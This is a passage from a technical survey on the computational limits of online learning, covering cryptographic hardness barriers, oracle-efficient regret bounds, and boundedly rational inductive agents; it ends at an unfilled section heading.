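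*Halfspaces* show the same contrast between clean and noisy data. A halfspace labels a point by whether a weighted sum of its coordinates is positive, much as a single artificial neuron does. If some halfspace fits all the data, a learner can find one in polynomial time. Tiegel (2022), in *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems*, notes that efficient learning is still possible when the best halfspace in $M$ dimensions has an error rate of the order of $\log M / M$. Tiegel proves that with slightly more noise, no polynomial-time algorithm can get noticeably below an error rate of $1/2$, even though the best halfspace's error rate tends to zero as $M$ grows. This limit applies even to learners that can use rules other than halfspaces. The proof assumes that it is hard to find approximately shortest vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points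 in many dimensions.

A good regret bound against halfspaces would refute this assumption. One could run the online learner on random examples, stop it at a random round, and keep the rule it was using. On average, this rule's error rate exceeds the best halfspace's by at most the learner's regret per round.

The problem is somewhat easier when the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution. An older algorithm then gets within $\epsilon$ of the best halfspace in time $M^{O(1/\epsilon^2)}$, which is polynomial for any fixed $\epsilon$. But Tiegel proves that the exponent must grow almost this fast as $\epsilon$ shrinks, and $1/\epsilon^2$ is already 100 at $\epsilon = 0.1$. This result also rules out a learner with regret $\text{poly}(M) \cdot T^{1-\alpha}$, which would need only time polynomial in both $M$ and $1/\epsilon$.

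The order of the examples can also make a class hard to learn. In the *PAC* ("probably approximately correct") model, examples are drawn independently from a fixed, unknown distribution, and the learner must find a rule that is usually right on further examples from it. In the *mistake-bound* model, an adversary chooses the examples one at a time, and the learner may make only polynomially many mistakes. Avrim Blum proved in 1990 that if one-way functions exist, some class is efficiently learnable in the PAC model but not in the mistake-bound model.

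*A Computational Separation between Private Learning and Online Learning* (Bun, 2020) describes how Blum's class works. Each function has a secret, exponentially long sequence of labeled strings. Given any string in the sequence, one can quickly compute any later string and its label, but no fast algorithm can go backwards. A PAC learner only has to store the earliest string in its sample. With 1,000 examples, the strings before this one make up only about 0.1% of the distribution on average, and the learner can compute the labels of the rest. However, an adversary can present the sequence in reverse order, so that the learner cannot compute any new label from the strings it has already seen.

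Bun extends Blum's result from mistake bounds to regret by showing that no efficient learner has regret $\text{poly}(d) \cdot T^{1-\alpha}$ on this class, where $d$ is the input length. Bun also gives a reason, separate from Pitt's delaying trick, for requiring the power $T^{1-\alpha}$ rather than any sublinear function. There are only $2^d$ inputs, so $\log_2 T$ is at most $d$. Even a learner that is always wrong then has regret $T \leq d \cdot T / \log_2 T$, which is a polynomial in $d$ times a sublinear function of $T$. *PAC Learning to Sample* (2026) modifies Blum's class to show that a learner may be able to generate new examples efficiently even where efficient online prediction is impossible. An agent usually cannot choose the order of its observations, so efficient PAC learning of a class does not ensure a regret bound for it.

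Some computational-statistical gaps disappear with a little more data, and these do not prevent low regret. Blanc and colleagues construct such a gap from logical formulas with $n$ variables. Each function in their class corresponds to one formula. When the input consists of that formula and a position $i$, the function outputs bit $i$ of an encoded solution to the formula, and on all other inputs it outputs 0. One informative example reveals the formula, which a slow learner can then solve. A fast learner cannot, but it can read the solution off the labels after about $n$ examples. Under a stronger version of the assumption that P ≠ NP, any learner that sees fewer than a certain fraction of $n$ examples needs exponential time. But a fast learner that memorizes the labels makes only about $n$ mistakes, well within a bound of $\text{poly}(n) \cdot T^{1-\alpha}$.

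### The assumptions and their status in late 2026

Blanc and colleagues base their gap on the hardness of NP problems, but problems that stay intractable with any amount of data seem to need stronger assumptions. NP-hardness means only that some instances are hard, whereas a one-way function requires a way to generate hard instances at random, together with their solutions. Applebaum, Barak and Xiao showed in 2008 that certain standard kinds of proof cannot derive the intractability of learning from NP-hardness unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which few theorists expect.

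Liu and Pass connect one-way functions with a problem close to the one a class-wide learner faces. For a time limit $t$, let $K^t(x)$ be the length of the shortest program that prints the string $x$ within $t(|x|)$ steps. They call $K^t$ *mildly hard on average* if there is a polynomial $p$ such that every randomized polynomial-time algorithm fails to compute it on at least a fraction $1/p(n)$ of all $n$-bit strings, for all large $n$. They prove that, for every polynomial $t(n) \geq (1+\epsilon)n$ with a constant $\epsilon > 0$, one-way functions exist if and only if $K^t$ is mildly hard on average.

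$K^t$ is easy to approximate for most strings, because most strings have no short description. Guessing 1,000 for every 1,000-bit string gives a value within about 20 bits of the truth for all but about one string in a million. It is hard to compute $K^t$ exactly and to recognize the rare strings that have short programs.

To get a one-way function from the hardness of $K^t$, Liu and Pass define a function that takes a length $\ell$ and a string of bits. It runs the first $\ell$ bits as a program for $t$ steps and returns $\ell$ together with the output. Someone who could invert this function could compute $K^t(x)$ by looking for a program of each length that prints $x$ and taking the length of the shortest one found. So if $K^t$ is hard to compute, the function is hard to invert on at least some fraction of inputs, and a standard technique turns it into a full one-way function.

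For the converse, Liu and Pass start from a pseudorandom generator. Its outputs look random but have short descriptions, namely the generator's code and the seed, whereas truly random strings almost never have short descriptions. An algorithm for $K^t$ could therefore tell them apart. But the generator's outputs are rare among all strings, so an algorithm that sometimes errs might err on exactly these. To prevent this, they construct a generator whose outputs are spread widely enough.

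An older equivalence, proved by Impagliazzo and Levin, concerns prediction directly. To extrapolate a polynomial-time program that prints a string from random bits, one must look at the beginning of its output and sample a realistic continuation. This can be done efficiently for every such program if and only if one-way functions do not exist. So the assumption that one-way functions exist is not just a convenient way to prove the barrier, because if it is false, all these programs can be extrapolated efficiently.

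Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, which was still an open question on 28 November 2026, according to *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026). That same week, Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue about circuits made of additions and multiplications. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) calls it a long-standing "warmup" for P ≠ NP. It does not imply that one-way functions exist. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would not imply that, since the hard instances might be too rare to find by random sampling.

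AI systems have weakened some of the candidates. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The US government's new standards for resisting quantum computers are unaffected. The argument from pseudorandom functions requires only that one one-way function exist, so it still holds if a particular cipher is broken.

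The result about halfspaces depends specifically on lattice problems. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports on four papers that Anthropic published about lattices. Three support the security of lattice-based encryption. The fourth describes a quantum attack on two standards, but the attack would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that Anthropic said its results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". Structured lattices have extra regularity that makes encryption faster, whereas Tiegel's assumption is about lattices in general.

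The hardness of LPN has less theoretical support than that of the corresponding lattice problem, *learning with errors*, whose random instances are provably as hard as certain lattice problems in the worst case. *Hardness Amplification for (Sparse) LPN* (2026) notes that similar proofs for LPN start from problems far from the settings that cryptographers use, and don't rule out algorithms only slightly slower than polynomial time. The main evidence that LPN is hard is therefore that decades of attacks have failed. Shiu (2026), in *Quantum Approaches to Learning Parity with Noise*, describes the best classical attacks as still exponential at the sizes of interest.

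### Artificial sequences and practical success

These problems may be artificial, since nobody expects an agent to predict the output of a cipher. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024), in *Exploration is Harder than Prediction*, accept that supervised learning is often computationally easy in practice, with examples from speech recognition to protein folding. But they point out that it is hard to say precisely which structure in natural data makes learning tractable, and that a growing number of hardness results show that the standard assumptions are not enough. Practical success is good evidence that some large class of problems is learnable, but it doesn't identify which class to put in a regret bound.

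One way to exclude artificial cases is to consider only data that some efficient process could generate. *Samplability makes learning easier* (2025) finds that this restriction can make learning easier. The restriction does not remove the barrier, however, because a short, fast program with a random key generates the sequence in the pseudorandom-function argument. Such data also occur in the real world, since an agent that observes internet traffic constantly receives encrypted messages.

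A better form of the objection is that the comparison is unfair, because the winning program contains a key that its designer could not have known. If the designer must choose a program before the key is drawn, every fast program of moderate size earns about $T/2$ on average, assuming the function is secure against such programs too. A learner that guesses is then almost as good as the best program the designer could have chosen, even though its regret is $T/2$. High regret against the class of efficient programs therefore doesn't always mean that an agent is badly designed.

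The barrier applies to class-wide guarantees for all short, fast programs. Program-by-program guarantees remain possible because they allow the learner to wait $2^n$ rounds before it finds the key. Bounds also remain possible for classes with enough structure, such as parity functions without noise or halfspaces that fit the data perfectly. Better data can also help. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (2025) proves that if one-way functions exist, some classes cannot be learned efficiently from examples that resemble the test but can be learned efficiently from a different set of training examples. In the construction, the choice of training examples encodes information that the learner could not have computed.

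Polynomial-time learners whose actions affect their environment can handle decision problems with few states, and some larger ones with linear structure, provided that no mistake is irreversible. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy considers these classes of problems too narrow to capture sophisticated models of the real world, and adds that they usually include no preference for simple hypotheses.

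## Competing through an optimization oracle

A learner that competes with a large class of policies must find policies that fit the data so far, and must also keep doing well as new data arrive, possibly from an adversary. To study the second task on its own, theorists assume the first is easy and give the learner an *optimization oracle*, a subroutine that takes any set of data and returns the policy in the class that does best on it. A learner is *oracle-efficient* if it runs in polynomial time when each oracle call counts as one step.

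Dudík, Haghtalab and colleagues (2016) point out in *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning and Auction Design* that the online problem is at least as hard as the offline one, so a fast offline optimizer is the least one can assume. They add that many offline problems have good heuristic solvers but no known polynomial-time algorithm, and an oracle-efficient learner can use such a solver unchanged.

For the class of all short, fast programs, however, assuming an oracle ignores the cryptographic barrier. In the prediction problem with a hidden 128-bit key, an oracle could find the key from slightly more than 128 labels, because almost certainly no other key would fit them. A polynomial-time program that did this would break the pseudorandom function. So if one-way functions exist, this class has no fast oracle, and oracle-based bounds are useful only for smaller classes or for data that a practical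 optimizer can handle.

### Follow-the-perturbed-leader

The obvious way to use an oracle is *follow-the-leader*, which calls it on all past data in every round and does what the best policy so far would do. If the data are independent draws from a fixed distribution, its regret is of the order $\sqrt{T \log N}$ against $N$ policies. Against an adversary, its regret can grow linearly in $T$. Suppose there are two experts, whose losses are (½, 0) in the first round and then alternate between (0, 1) and (1, 0). After every round, the expert with the lower total loss is about to lose 1. The learner therefore loses 1 in every round from the second on, while each expert loses only about $T/2$ in total.

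*Follow-the-perturbed-leader* prevents this by adding noise. James Hannan proposed the idea in 1957, and Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala developed it into a general method in 2005. A simple version works as follows when the losses lie between 0 and 1 and do not depend on the learner's choices:

1. Before the first round, draw a random bonus $Z_i$ for each expert $i$ from an exponential distribution with mean $1/\eta$.
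2. In each round, follow the expert with the lowest value of $L_i - Z_i$, where $L_i$ is its total loss so far.

In the two-expert example, the experts' totals never differ by more than ½, but their bonuses typically differ by much more. The learner therefore almost always stays with one expert and, like that expert, loses about $T/2$.

To see why this works in general, imagine a learner that could include the current round's losses in the totals before choosing. Its total loss would exceed the best expert's by at most the largest bonus, which is at most $(1 + \ln N)/\eta$ on average. The real learner is one round behind, and this can cost it something extra only in rounds that change the leader. Such rounds are rare. Fix the bonuses of all the other experts. The current leader leads because its own bonus is above some threshold, and it certainly keeps the lead if its bonus is above the threshold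 by at least 1, since it can lose no more than 1 in a round. For an exponential distribution, the probability of this is at least $e^{-\eta}$, so the leader changes with probability at most $\eta$. The expected regret is therefore at most

$$\eta T + \frac{1 + \ln N}{\eta},$$

which equals $2\sqrt{T(1 + \ln N)}$ for the best choice of $\eta$. Against $2^{100}$ experts over a million rounds, this is about 16,800, nearly three times Hedge's bound of 5,900. A larger $\eta$ means smaller bonuses and more frequent changes of leader, so the noise has to be large enough to keep the choice stable but not so large that it hides real differences between the experts.

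This version still needs $2^{100}$ random numbers, and an oracle accepts only data, not a separate bonus for each expert. Kalai and Vempala avoid both problems when losses are linear in a small number of quantities. For example, a network of 100 roads can have billions of routes, but the travel time of a route is the sum of the times on its roads. The learner can add noise to each road's total time and run an ordinary shortest-path algorithm, so 100 random numbers are enough.

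### The square-root barrier

Without such structure, an oracle helps much less. Hazan and Koren (2015), in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, consider $N$ arbitrary experts and an adversary who picks an action in each round. The learner does not know the loss function in advance, but it can look up the loss of any expert against any adversary action and ask an oracle for the best expert against any weighted list of adversary actions. Each request takes constant time, apart from the time to write out the list. Hazan and Koren ask how much total computing time the learner needs before its average regret falls below $\epsilon$.

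Their algorithm needs about $\sqrt{N}/\epsilon^2$ steps, up to log factors, compared with $N/\epsilon^2$ for Hedge. It uses the oracle to find the current leader after each round. Suppose the experts are ranked by the last round in which they lead, with the eventual winner first. If the learner samples about $2\sqrt{N} \ln T$ experts at random, its sample very probably includes one of the top $\sqrt{N}$. Until the last round in which this expert leads, the learner only has to compete with the best expert in its sample, since this expert is the best overall at that point. After that round, at most $\sqrt{N}$ different experts ever lead, and a second algorithm competes with them by tracking the leaders that the oracle returns. The learner does not know when to switch, so it combines the two algorithms with a small version of Hedge.

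Hazan and Koren also prove that no algorithm can do better than $\sqrt{N}$, up to log factors. They divide $N = n^2$ experts into $n$ blocks of $n$ and choose one good expert at random in each block. The adversary's actions are numbered like the experts, and in round $t$ the adversary plays the number of the good expert in block $t$. In that round, the good experts in block $t$ and later blocks have loss 0, and all other experts have loss 1. The good expert in the last block therefore has loss 0 in every round.

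Each round reveals one good expert, but this expert loses in every later round. To avoid losses, the learner has to find a good expert in a block whose turn has not yet come. The oracle does not help with this, because for any list of adversary actions that the learner submits, one of the numbers already on the list is a correct answer. The learner must therefore search the blocks itself, and each good expert is one of $n$. Hazan and Koren show that an average regret below ½ requires looking at about $n/4 = \sqrt{N}/4$ experts or more in expectation. They adapt the construction to yes-or-no classification, with the same result.

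For $N = 2^{100}$, $\sqrt{N}$ is about $10^{15}$. Reducing average regret to 1% multiplies this by $10^4$, before constants and log factors. For 200-bit programs, $\sqrt{N}$ is about $10^{30}$. In statistical learning, where the examples are independent, a learner with an oracle needs only about $\log N$ examples for a fixed accuracy, and $\ln 2^{100}$ is about 69. So the online problem can be exponentially harder than the statistical one, even when fitting the data takes no time.

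Unlike the cryptographic barrier, this result needs no unproven assumption, but it applies only to learners that access the class solely through the oracle. A learner designed for a particular class may be able to exploit its structure, though this does not help with Blum's class if one-way functions exist.

Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami (2025), in *Tradeoffs between Mistakes and ERM Oracle Calls*, prove a related limit in terms of the Littlestone dimension $d$ of a class of rules. If some rule in the class is always right, a learner that knows the class makes at most $d$ mistakes. A learner that has only an ERM (*empirical risk minimization*) oracle, which returns the rule with the lowest loss on the data, can be forced to make on the order of $2^d$ mistakes, however many calls it makes. With $d = 30$, that is about a billion mistakes instead of 30. The exponential factor disappears if the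 learner knows all the inputs in advance, but not their labels. It then needs only a weaker oracle that reports whether some rule in the class fits the data perfectly. However, the method takes about $T^{v+1}$ calls over $T$ rounds, where $v$ is the VC dimension. This is polynomial for fixed $v$, but with $v = 5$ and a million rounds it is about $10^{36}$ calls.

### Classes and data that escape the barrier

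Dudík and colleagues identify policy classes for which the learner can add noise through the oracle. The learner draws $m$ random numbers and gives each policy a bonus that is a different weighted sum of them, rather than drawing a separate bonus for each policy. For any two policies, the weights on at least one of these numbers must differ by more than a small margin, so that the noise can separate the policies. For each of the $m$ numbers, there must also be a small set of made-up data that changes the policies' scores exactly as the weights require. The learner then adds this made-up data, scaled by the noise, to the real history and calls the oracle once per round.

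In a simple special case, there are $m$ adversary actions such that any two policies receive different rewards on at least one of them. If the smallest such difference is $\delta$, the regret is of the order $m\sqrt{T}/\delta$. For example, if the policies are all $2^{100}$ ways to label 100 possible inputs, any two of them differ on at least one input, so the regret is of the order $100\sqrt{T}$ and the learner needs only one oracle call per round. Dudík and colleagues apply their method to auctions in which the seller sets a separate reserve price for each bidder. They write the reserve prices in binary and show that small sets of made-up bids can reproduce noise on each digit.

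Hazan and Koren's experts lack this structure, since separating the good ones takes about $\sqrt{N}$ adversary actions, none of which the learner knows beforehand. The class of all short programs also lacks it, because for every $n$-bit string the class contains a program that outputs 1 on that string and 0 on all others, and separating these programs takes $2^n - 1$ inputs.

Restrictions on the data can also remove the barrier. In *smoothed online learning*, an adversary chooses each input's distribution and may react to everything that has happened. Each distribution must have density at most $1/\sigma$ relative to a fixed *base measure*, so the adversary cannot concentrate on too few inputs. If $\sigma = 1$, the inputs are independent draws from the base measure. If $\sigma = 0.001$ and the base measure is uniform, the adversary can restrict the next input to any 0.1% of the possibilities,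 but not to a smaller share. This rules out the attack on threshold rules, which needs ever smaller intervals.

Haghtalab, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries*, give a learner for this setting that samples extra inputs from the base measure, labels them at random and adds them to the history before it calls the oracle. The random examples serve as the noise. For yes-or-no classification with VC dimension $d$, its regret is, up to log factors,

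$$\sqrt{d T \sigma^{-1/2}}.$$

With $d = 10$, $\sigma = 0.01$ and a million rounds, this is about 10,000, or 1% per round. Without a limit on computation, the best achievable regret is roughly $\sqrt{dT \ln(1/\sigma)}$, so the efficient learner's regret grows much faster as $\sigma$ shrinks. Some such dependence is unavoidable, because Haghtalab and colleagues prove that any algorithm taking fewer than about $\sqrt{d/\sigma}$ steps has regret at least on the order of $\sqrt{T (d/\sigma)^{1/2}}$ in some cases.

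This matters when $\sigma$ is exponentially small. Every distribution over 100-bit strings is smoothed with $\sigma = 2^{-100}$ relative to the uniform distribution, so at that value the assumption excludes no distribution. With $d = 1$, the threshold $\sqrt{d/\sigma}$ is then $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$ steps, the same as Hazan and Koren's figure for $2^{100}$ experts.

The learner of 2022 needs to know the base measure. Voitovych, Block and colleagues (2026), in *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning*, remove this requirement. Their learner adds fresh Gaussian noise to the loss of each past example and refits, with one oracle call per round:

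$$\hat f_t = \arg\min_{f} \sum_{s<t} \left[ \ell(f(X_s), Y_s) + G_s f(X_s) \right].$$

Here $X_s$ and $Y_s$ are the past inputs and labels, and the $G_s$ are the random numbers. The learner attaches the noise to past inputs, so it does not need to invent new ones. It also does not need to know $\sigma$ or $T$. Its regret is about $d\sqrt{T/\sigma}$ up to log factors, which is within a factor of $\sqrt{d}$ of the best possible when the base measure is unknown. GPT-6 Astra suggested the algorithm and helped the authors complete the proof.

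Smoothing does not cover policies that read their whole history, as policies do in the definition of bounded optimality. Histories of different lengths are different inputs, so the base measure would have to give a weight of at least $\sigma$ to the histories of each length. Over $T$ rounds, $\sigma$ is therefore at most $1/T$, and far smaller if many different histories are possible. The bound $d\sqrt{T/\sigma}$ is then at least $dT$, which guarantees nothing. Smoothed bounds are informative only for policies that respond to the current observation or to a summary of the past that keeps varying within a fixed range.

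If the inputs are independent draws from an unknown distribution and only the losses are adversarial, the oracle removes nearly all of the computational difficulty. Buzaglo and Hazan (2026), in *Oracle-Efficient Online Classification with Stochastic Inputs and Adversarial Outputs*, analyse essentially the same Gaussian method and prove regret of order $\sqrt{T \log N} \cdot \log^2 T$ with at most one oracle call per round, settling a question open since 2012. But the log factor is large enough to matter. At a million rounds $\ln^2 T$ is about 191, and for $N = 2^{100}$ the bound exceeds $T$ even if the hidden constant is 1.

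Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (2026) earlier achieved nearly optimal regret in *Oracle-efficient Hybrid Learning with Constrained Adversaries* by assuming that the adversary picks its labeling functions from a known class of limited complexity. Their learner makes on the order of $T^2$ oracle calls in total.

### When the learner sees only its own loss

In a *contextual bandit* problem, the learner sees a context, such as a patient's record, chooses one of $K$ actions, and sees only that action's loss. The action does not affect later contexts; when it does, the learner may need other kinds of oracle. *Exp4*, a version of Hedge, has regret of order $\sqrt{KT \log N}$ in contextual bandit problems, but it keeps a weight for every policy.

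Buzaglo and Hazan reduce this problem to yes-or-no classification. They turn each policy into a classifier that takes a context and an action and outputs 1 if the policy would choose that action. The learner uses a *value oracle*, which returns the lowest total cost that any policy achieves on given data, but not the policy itself. In each round, the learner proceeds as follows:

1. With a small probability $\gamma$, explore. Choose an action uniformly at random, and store the context, the action and the observed loss.
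2. Otherwise, draw fresh Gaussian noise for every stored round. A policy's score is the sum of the noisy losses of those stored rounds in which it would have chosen the stored action.
3. For each action $a$, add a penalty of 1 to the score of every policy that would not choose $a$ in the current context. Ask the oracle for the lowest resulting score.
4. Take the action for which this number is smallest.

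Step 3 finds the action that the perturbed leader would choose. The leader avoids the penalty only when $a$ is that action, so that action has the lowest number. Random exploration makes the stored context-action pairs independent draws from a fixed distribution, as the classification result requires.

Exploration adds up to $\gamma T$ to the regret, and learning from so few rounds adds roughly $K\sqrt{T \log N / \gamma}$. Balancing the two gives a regret of about $K^{2/3} T^{2/3} (\log N)^{1/3}$, times $\log^{4/3} T$. With 10 actions and $2^{100}$ policies, the theorem's exact setting of $\gamma$ equals 1 until $T$ exceeds about 1.3 billion, so in shorter runs the algorithm would only explore.

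Two months later, *Near-Optimal Regret for Oracle-Efficient Adversarial Contextual Bandits* (Banihashem and Hajiaghayi, 2026) matched the rate of Exp4 up to a log factor, achieving $\sqrt{KT \log(2N)} \cdot \log(2KT)$. The result assumes that the learner can draw extra contexts from the true distribution and that the adversary fixes all the loss functions in advance.

Foster and Rakhlin's SquareCB algorithm of 2020 uses a *regression oracle* instead, which predicts the reward of each action. If $\hat f(a)$ is the predicted reward of action $a$ and $b$ is the action with the highest prediction, every other action has probability

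$$p(a) = \frac{1}{K + \gamma\,(\hat f(b) - \hat f(a))},$$

and $b$ has the rest. In this formula $\gamma$ controls how strongly the learner favours the best prediction. With three actions, $\gamma = 100$ and predictions of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, the probabilities are about 90%, 8% and 2%. The learner samples an action, observes its reward and passes the result to the oracle. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) gives the regret as of the order $\sqrt{KT \cdot R}$, where $R$ is the oracle's own estimation error.

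SquareCB takes little computation to run, but its oracle must predict well round by round, on contexts that an adversary may choose, rather than only fit past data. The oracle therefore has to handle the difficulty of online learning. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) notes that $R$ is only of order $\log N$ for a class of $N$ reward functions, but the general method for achieving this tracks all $N$ functions. The analysis also assumes that some function in the class predicts the average rewards correctly, so it covers the realizable case but not the agnostic one.

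### How to audit an oracle-based bound

The term "oracle-efficient" covers subroutines of very different strength, and learners that need very different things besides the oracle.

| Learner | Oracle | Calls | Further requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haghtalab and colleagues, classification | ERM | 1 per round | smoothed inputs, known base measure |
| Voitovych and colleagues | weighted ERM | 1 per round | smoothed inputs |
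| Buzaglo and Hazan, classification | ERM | at most 1 per round | independent inputs |
| Buzaglo and Hazan, bandits | value | at most $K$ per round | independent contexts |
| Banihashem and Hajiaghayi | exact value | polynomial in $T$, $K$ and $\log N$ | extra samples of contexts |
| Okoroafor and colleagues | linear optimization | about $T^2$ in total | independent inputs, labels from a known class |
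| SquareCB | online regression | 1 per round | correct reward function in the class |

Even one call per round takes a lot of computation if each call retrains a model from scratch. Over a million rounds, the calls process $1 + 2 + \dots + 10^6$, or about $5 \times 10^{11}$, examples, even if each call makes only one pass over its data.

The accuracy that a theorem requires can also be far beyond what optimizers achieve. If Dudík and colleagues' oracle returns a policy whose total reward over the whole history is within $\epsilon$ of the best, their regret bound grows by $\epsilon T$. A policy that falls short by 1 unit of reward in a million rounds would be excellent in practice, but $\epsilon = 1$ adds $T$ to the bound, which then guarantees nothing. To keep the added term at 1% per round, $\epsilon$ must be at most 0.01, which over a million rounds is an accuracy of one part in 100 million.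 They also analyze oracles that guarantee only a fixed fraction of the optimum, such as half, but the learner then competes only with that fraction of the best policy's reward.

Theorists often suggest a trained neural network as the oracle. Voitovych and colleagues write that practitioners routinely solve ERM, at least approximately, by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for training networks. *A Simple Reduction Scheme for Constrained Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Contexts* (2026) allows a network as its regression oracle and treats it as a black box. But gradient descent does not certify how close its result is to the best network of that size, whose loss is usually unknown. *RIE-Greedy* (2026) points out that the usual definition of the oracle simplifies real training, which involves regularization and early stopping. These techniques are designed to return something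 other than the rule with the lowest loss on the data.

An oracle-based algorithm that uses a network can therefore work well even though its theorem doesn't apply. If training always returned the best member of some fixed smaller class, the bound would hold for that class. Ordinary training doesn't do this, since its result can depend on the random starting weights and the order of the examples. One can test the optimizer on artificial data generated by a known member of the class, where the best achievable loss is known. If the optimizer doesn't reach that loss, it isn't an oracle for the class, but reaching it is evidence only about data of that kind.

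## Weaker criteria that a bounded learner can meet

A theorem that assumes an optimization oracle doesn't count part of the computation that a real machine must do. Another approach still compares the learner with efficient programs but requires something weaker than reaching low regret quickly. Boundedly rational inductive agents must earn at least as much reward as any reliable program predicts they can. Other criteria require that no efficient program can exploit a logical inductor's probabilities, improve on an optimal polynomial-time estimator's estimates, or refute an outcome-indistinguishable predictor's predictions.

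### Promises and tests

Oesterheld and colleagues consider an agent that faces a sequence of decision problems. In round $t$ it sees a finite set of options, chooses one and receives a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. It never learns what rewards the other options would have given, and the theory does not even assume that those rewards are defined. The agent tries to maximize only the current round's reward, so the theory does not cover choices that give up reward now for more reward later.

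The agent must also give an estimate $e_t$ of the reward it is about to receive. Each hypothesis in a class $\mathbb{H}$ specifies a recommended option and a promised reward $h_t$ for every round. A *boundedly rational inductive agent* (BRIA) meets two conditions.

- **No overestimation.** The average of $e_t - r_t$ over the first $T$ rounds is at most zero in the limit.
- **Coverage.** The agent *rejects* a hypothesis in any round where the hypothesis promises more than $e_t$. If it does this infinitely often, it must have tested the hypothesis by taking the recommended option in some set of rounds $M$. The hypothesis's record, $\sum_{t \in M,\, t \leq T} (r_t - h_t)$, must go to minus infinity along the rounds of rejection.

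Each condition is easy to meet alone. An agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates, and one that always estimates 1 never rejects a hypothesis. To meet both, the agent has to earn the rewards that the reliable hypotheses predict.

The promises are meant to prevent biased tests. Suppose each round offers a set of numbers and the agent's reward is the number it picks. Taking the largest is the best rule, but if the agent tries it mainly when all the numbers are below ½, and tries a worse rule mainly when some are higher, the worse rule can have the higher average reward. With promises, the agent compares each rule's reward with its promise for that round, and the reward from taking the largest can match the promise every time. AIXI*tl* also selects programs by their own estimates, but it requires a proof that the estimates are never too high, whereas a BRIA tests them by experience.

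### Betting on digits of π

In one of Oesterheld and colleagues' examples, the agent can take a fixed payment $x_t$ between 0 and 1 or a bet that pays the $2^t$-th binary digit of π. A perfectly rational agent would compute the digit, which soon becomes infeasible. If no affordable computation predicts these digits better than chance, the sensible policy is to bet when $x_t$ is below ½ and take the payment when it is above. (Nobody knows whether some fast algorithm can guess remote digits better than chance.)

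A BRIA learns this policy by covering a few simple hypotheses. One recommends the payment and promises $x_t$. Its record is always 0, so the agent can reject it only finitely often, and the agent's estimate is eventually at least $x_t$. Others recommend the bet and promise $½ - \epsilon$, for smaller and smaller $\epsilon$. If the test rounds are uncorrelated with the digits, the bet pays ½ on average in the tests, and the records of these hypotheses rise without limit. The agent's estimate must therefore approach at least the larger of ½ and $x_t$. Since the agent is not allowed to overestimate, its average reward must reach that level too.

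If the payments are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this means 0.625 per round, compared with 0.5 for always taking the payment. An agent that knew the digits would earn 0.75, but the criterion does not require this because no hypothesis in the class can predict them.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove two general versions of this result. If an efficient hypothesis can identify an option and a payoff that the option guarantees, the agent's average reward is eventually at least the average of those guaranteed payoffs. If an option's payoffs look random to any program with the same computing time as the agent, the agent's average reward is eventually at least that option's mean payoff.

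### An auction among hypotheses

Their construction gives each hypothesis an account, which starts at zero, and holds an auction in every round:

1. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises or its whole wealth, whichever is smaller.
2. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the bid as its own estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.
4. Every hypothesis receives a small allowance. For example, hypothesis number $i$ receives $1/(t i^2)$ in round $t$.

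A hypothesis that always promises 1 but earns 0.4 soon runs out of money. The next time it wins by bidding everything it has, it is left with 0.4 plus the allowance, so from then on it bids roughly what it earns.

No account can go below zero, because no hypothesis bids more than its account holds. The winners' total losses, which are the agent's total overestimation, therefore cannot exceed the total allowance. With the allowance above, that limit is about 24 over a million rounds, or an average of 0.000024 per round.

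Coverage holds because a hypothesis that promises more than the agent's estimate can lose the auction only if it has too little money. Its allowances add up to an unlimited amount, so if it still has little money, it must have lost nearly all of them by breaking its promises in rounds that it won. It also cannot permanently stop winning while the agent keeps rejecting it, because its allowances would eventually let it bid its full promise.

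Hypothesis $i$ has received only about $(\ln T)/i^2$ by round $T$, so number 10 on the list may need about $10^{43}$ rounds before its allowance alone can cover a promise of 1. An allowance of $1/(\sqrt{t}\, i^2)$ reduces this to 2,500 rounds but raises the bound on average overestimation after a million rounds from 0.000024 to 0.0033. With this larger allowance, a typical 100-bit program, which is roughly number $2^{100}$ on the list, would still need about $2^{398}$ rounds.

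### Why the learner must outspend its comparators

Suppose the hypotheses are all those that take $O(g(t))$ time in round $t$. Oesterheld and colleagues prove in their first theorem that the auction can run in time $O(g(t)\, q(t))$, where $q$ is any function that is computable in $O(g(t))$ time and goes to infinity, however slowly. The agent only has to simulate the hypotheses that have already received an allowance, and it can admit new ones arbitrarily slowly. If $\log_2 t$ hypotheses are active in round $t$, for example, the agent simulates only about 20 after a million rounds. The overhead is this small because the theorem fixes the hypothesis before taking time to infinity. This order of limits also makes program-by-program regret bounds easy to achieve.

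Their second theorem shows that some overhead is unavoidable. Suppose that in infinitely many rounds the agent has at least two options and estimates a reward below 1. If the agent ran in $O(g(t))$ time, the class would contain a hypothesis that simulates the agent and, in each of those rounds, recommends an option the agent does not choose and promises 1. In all other rounds it promises 0. The agent rejects this hypothesis infinitely often but never takes its recommendation when it promises 1. Tests in the other rounds can't hurt the hypothesis's record, because no reward is below 0. The agent therefore fails to cover it.

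The same argument shows that no polynomial-time agent can cover all polynomial-time hypotheses. Asymptotic bounded optimality gives a program a machine that is faster by a constant factor, but no constant speedup is enough here, since $O(g(t))$ already includes every constant multiple of $g(t)$. A BRIA therefore has a guarantee only against programs that take less time than it does, whereas bounded optimality also compares an agent with programs that use all of its machine's time.

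### When the environment predicts the agent

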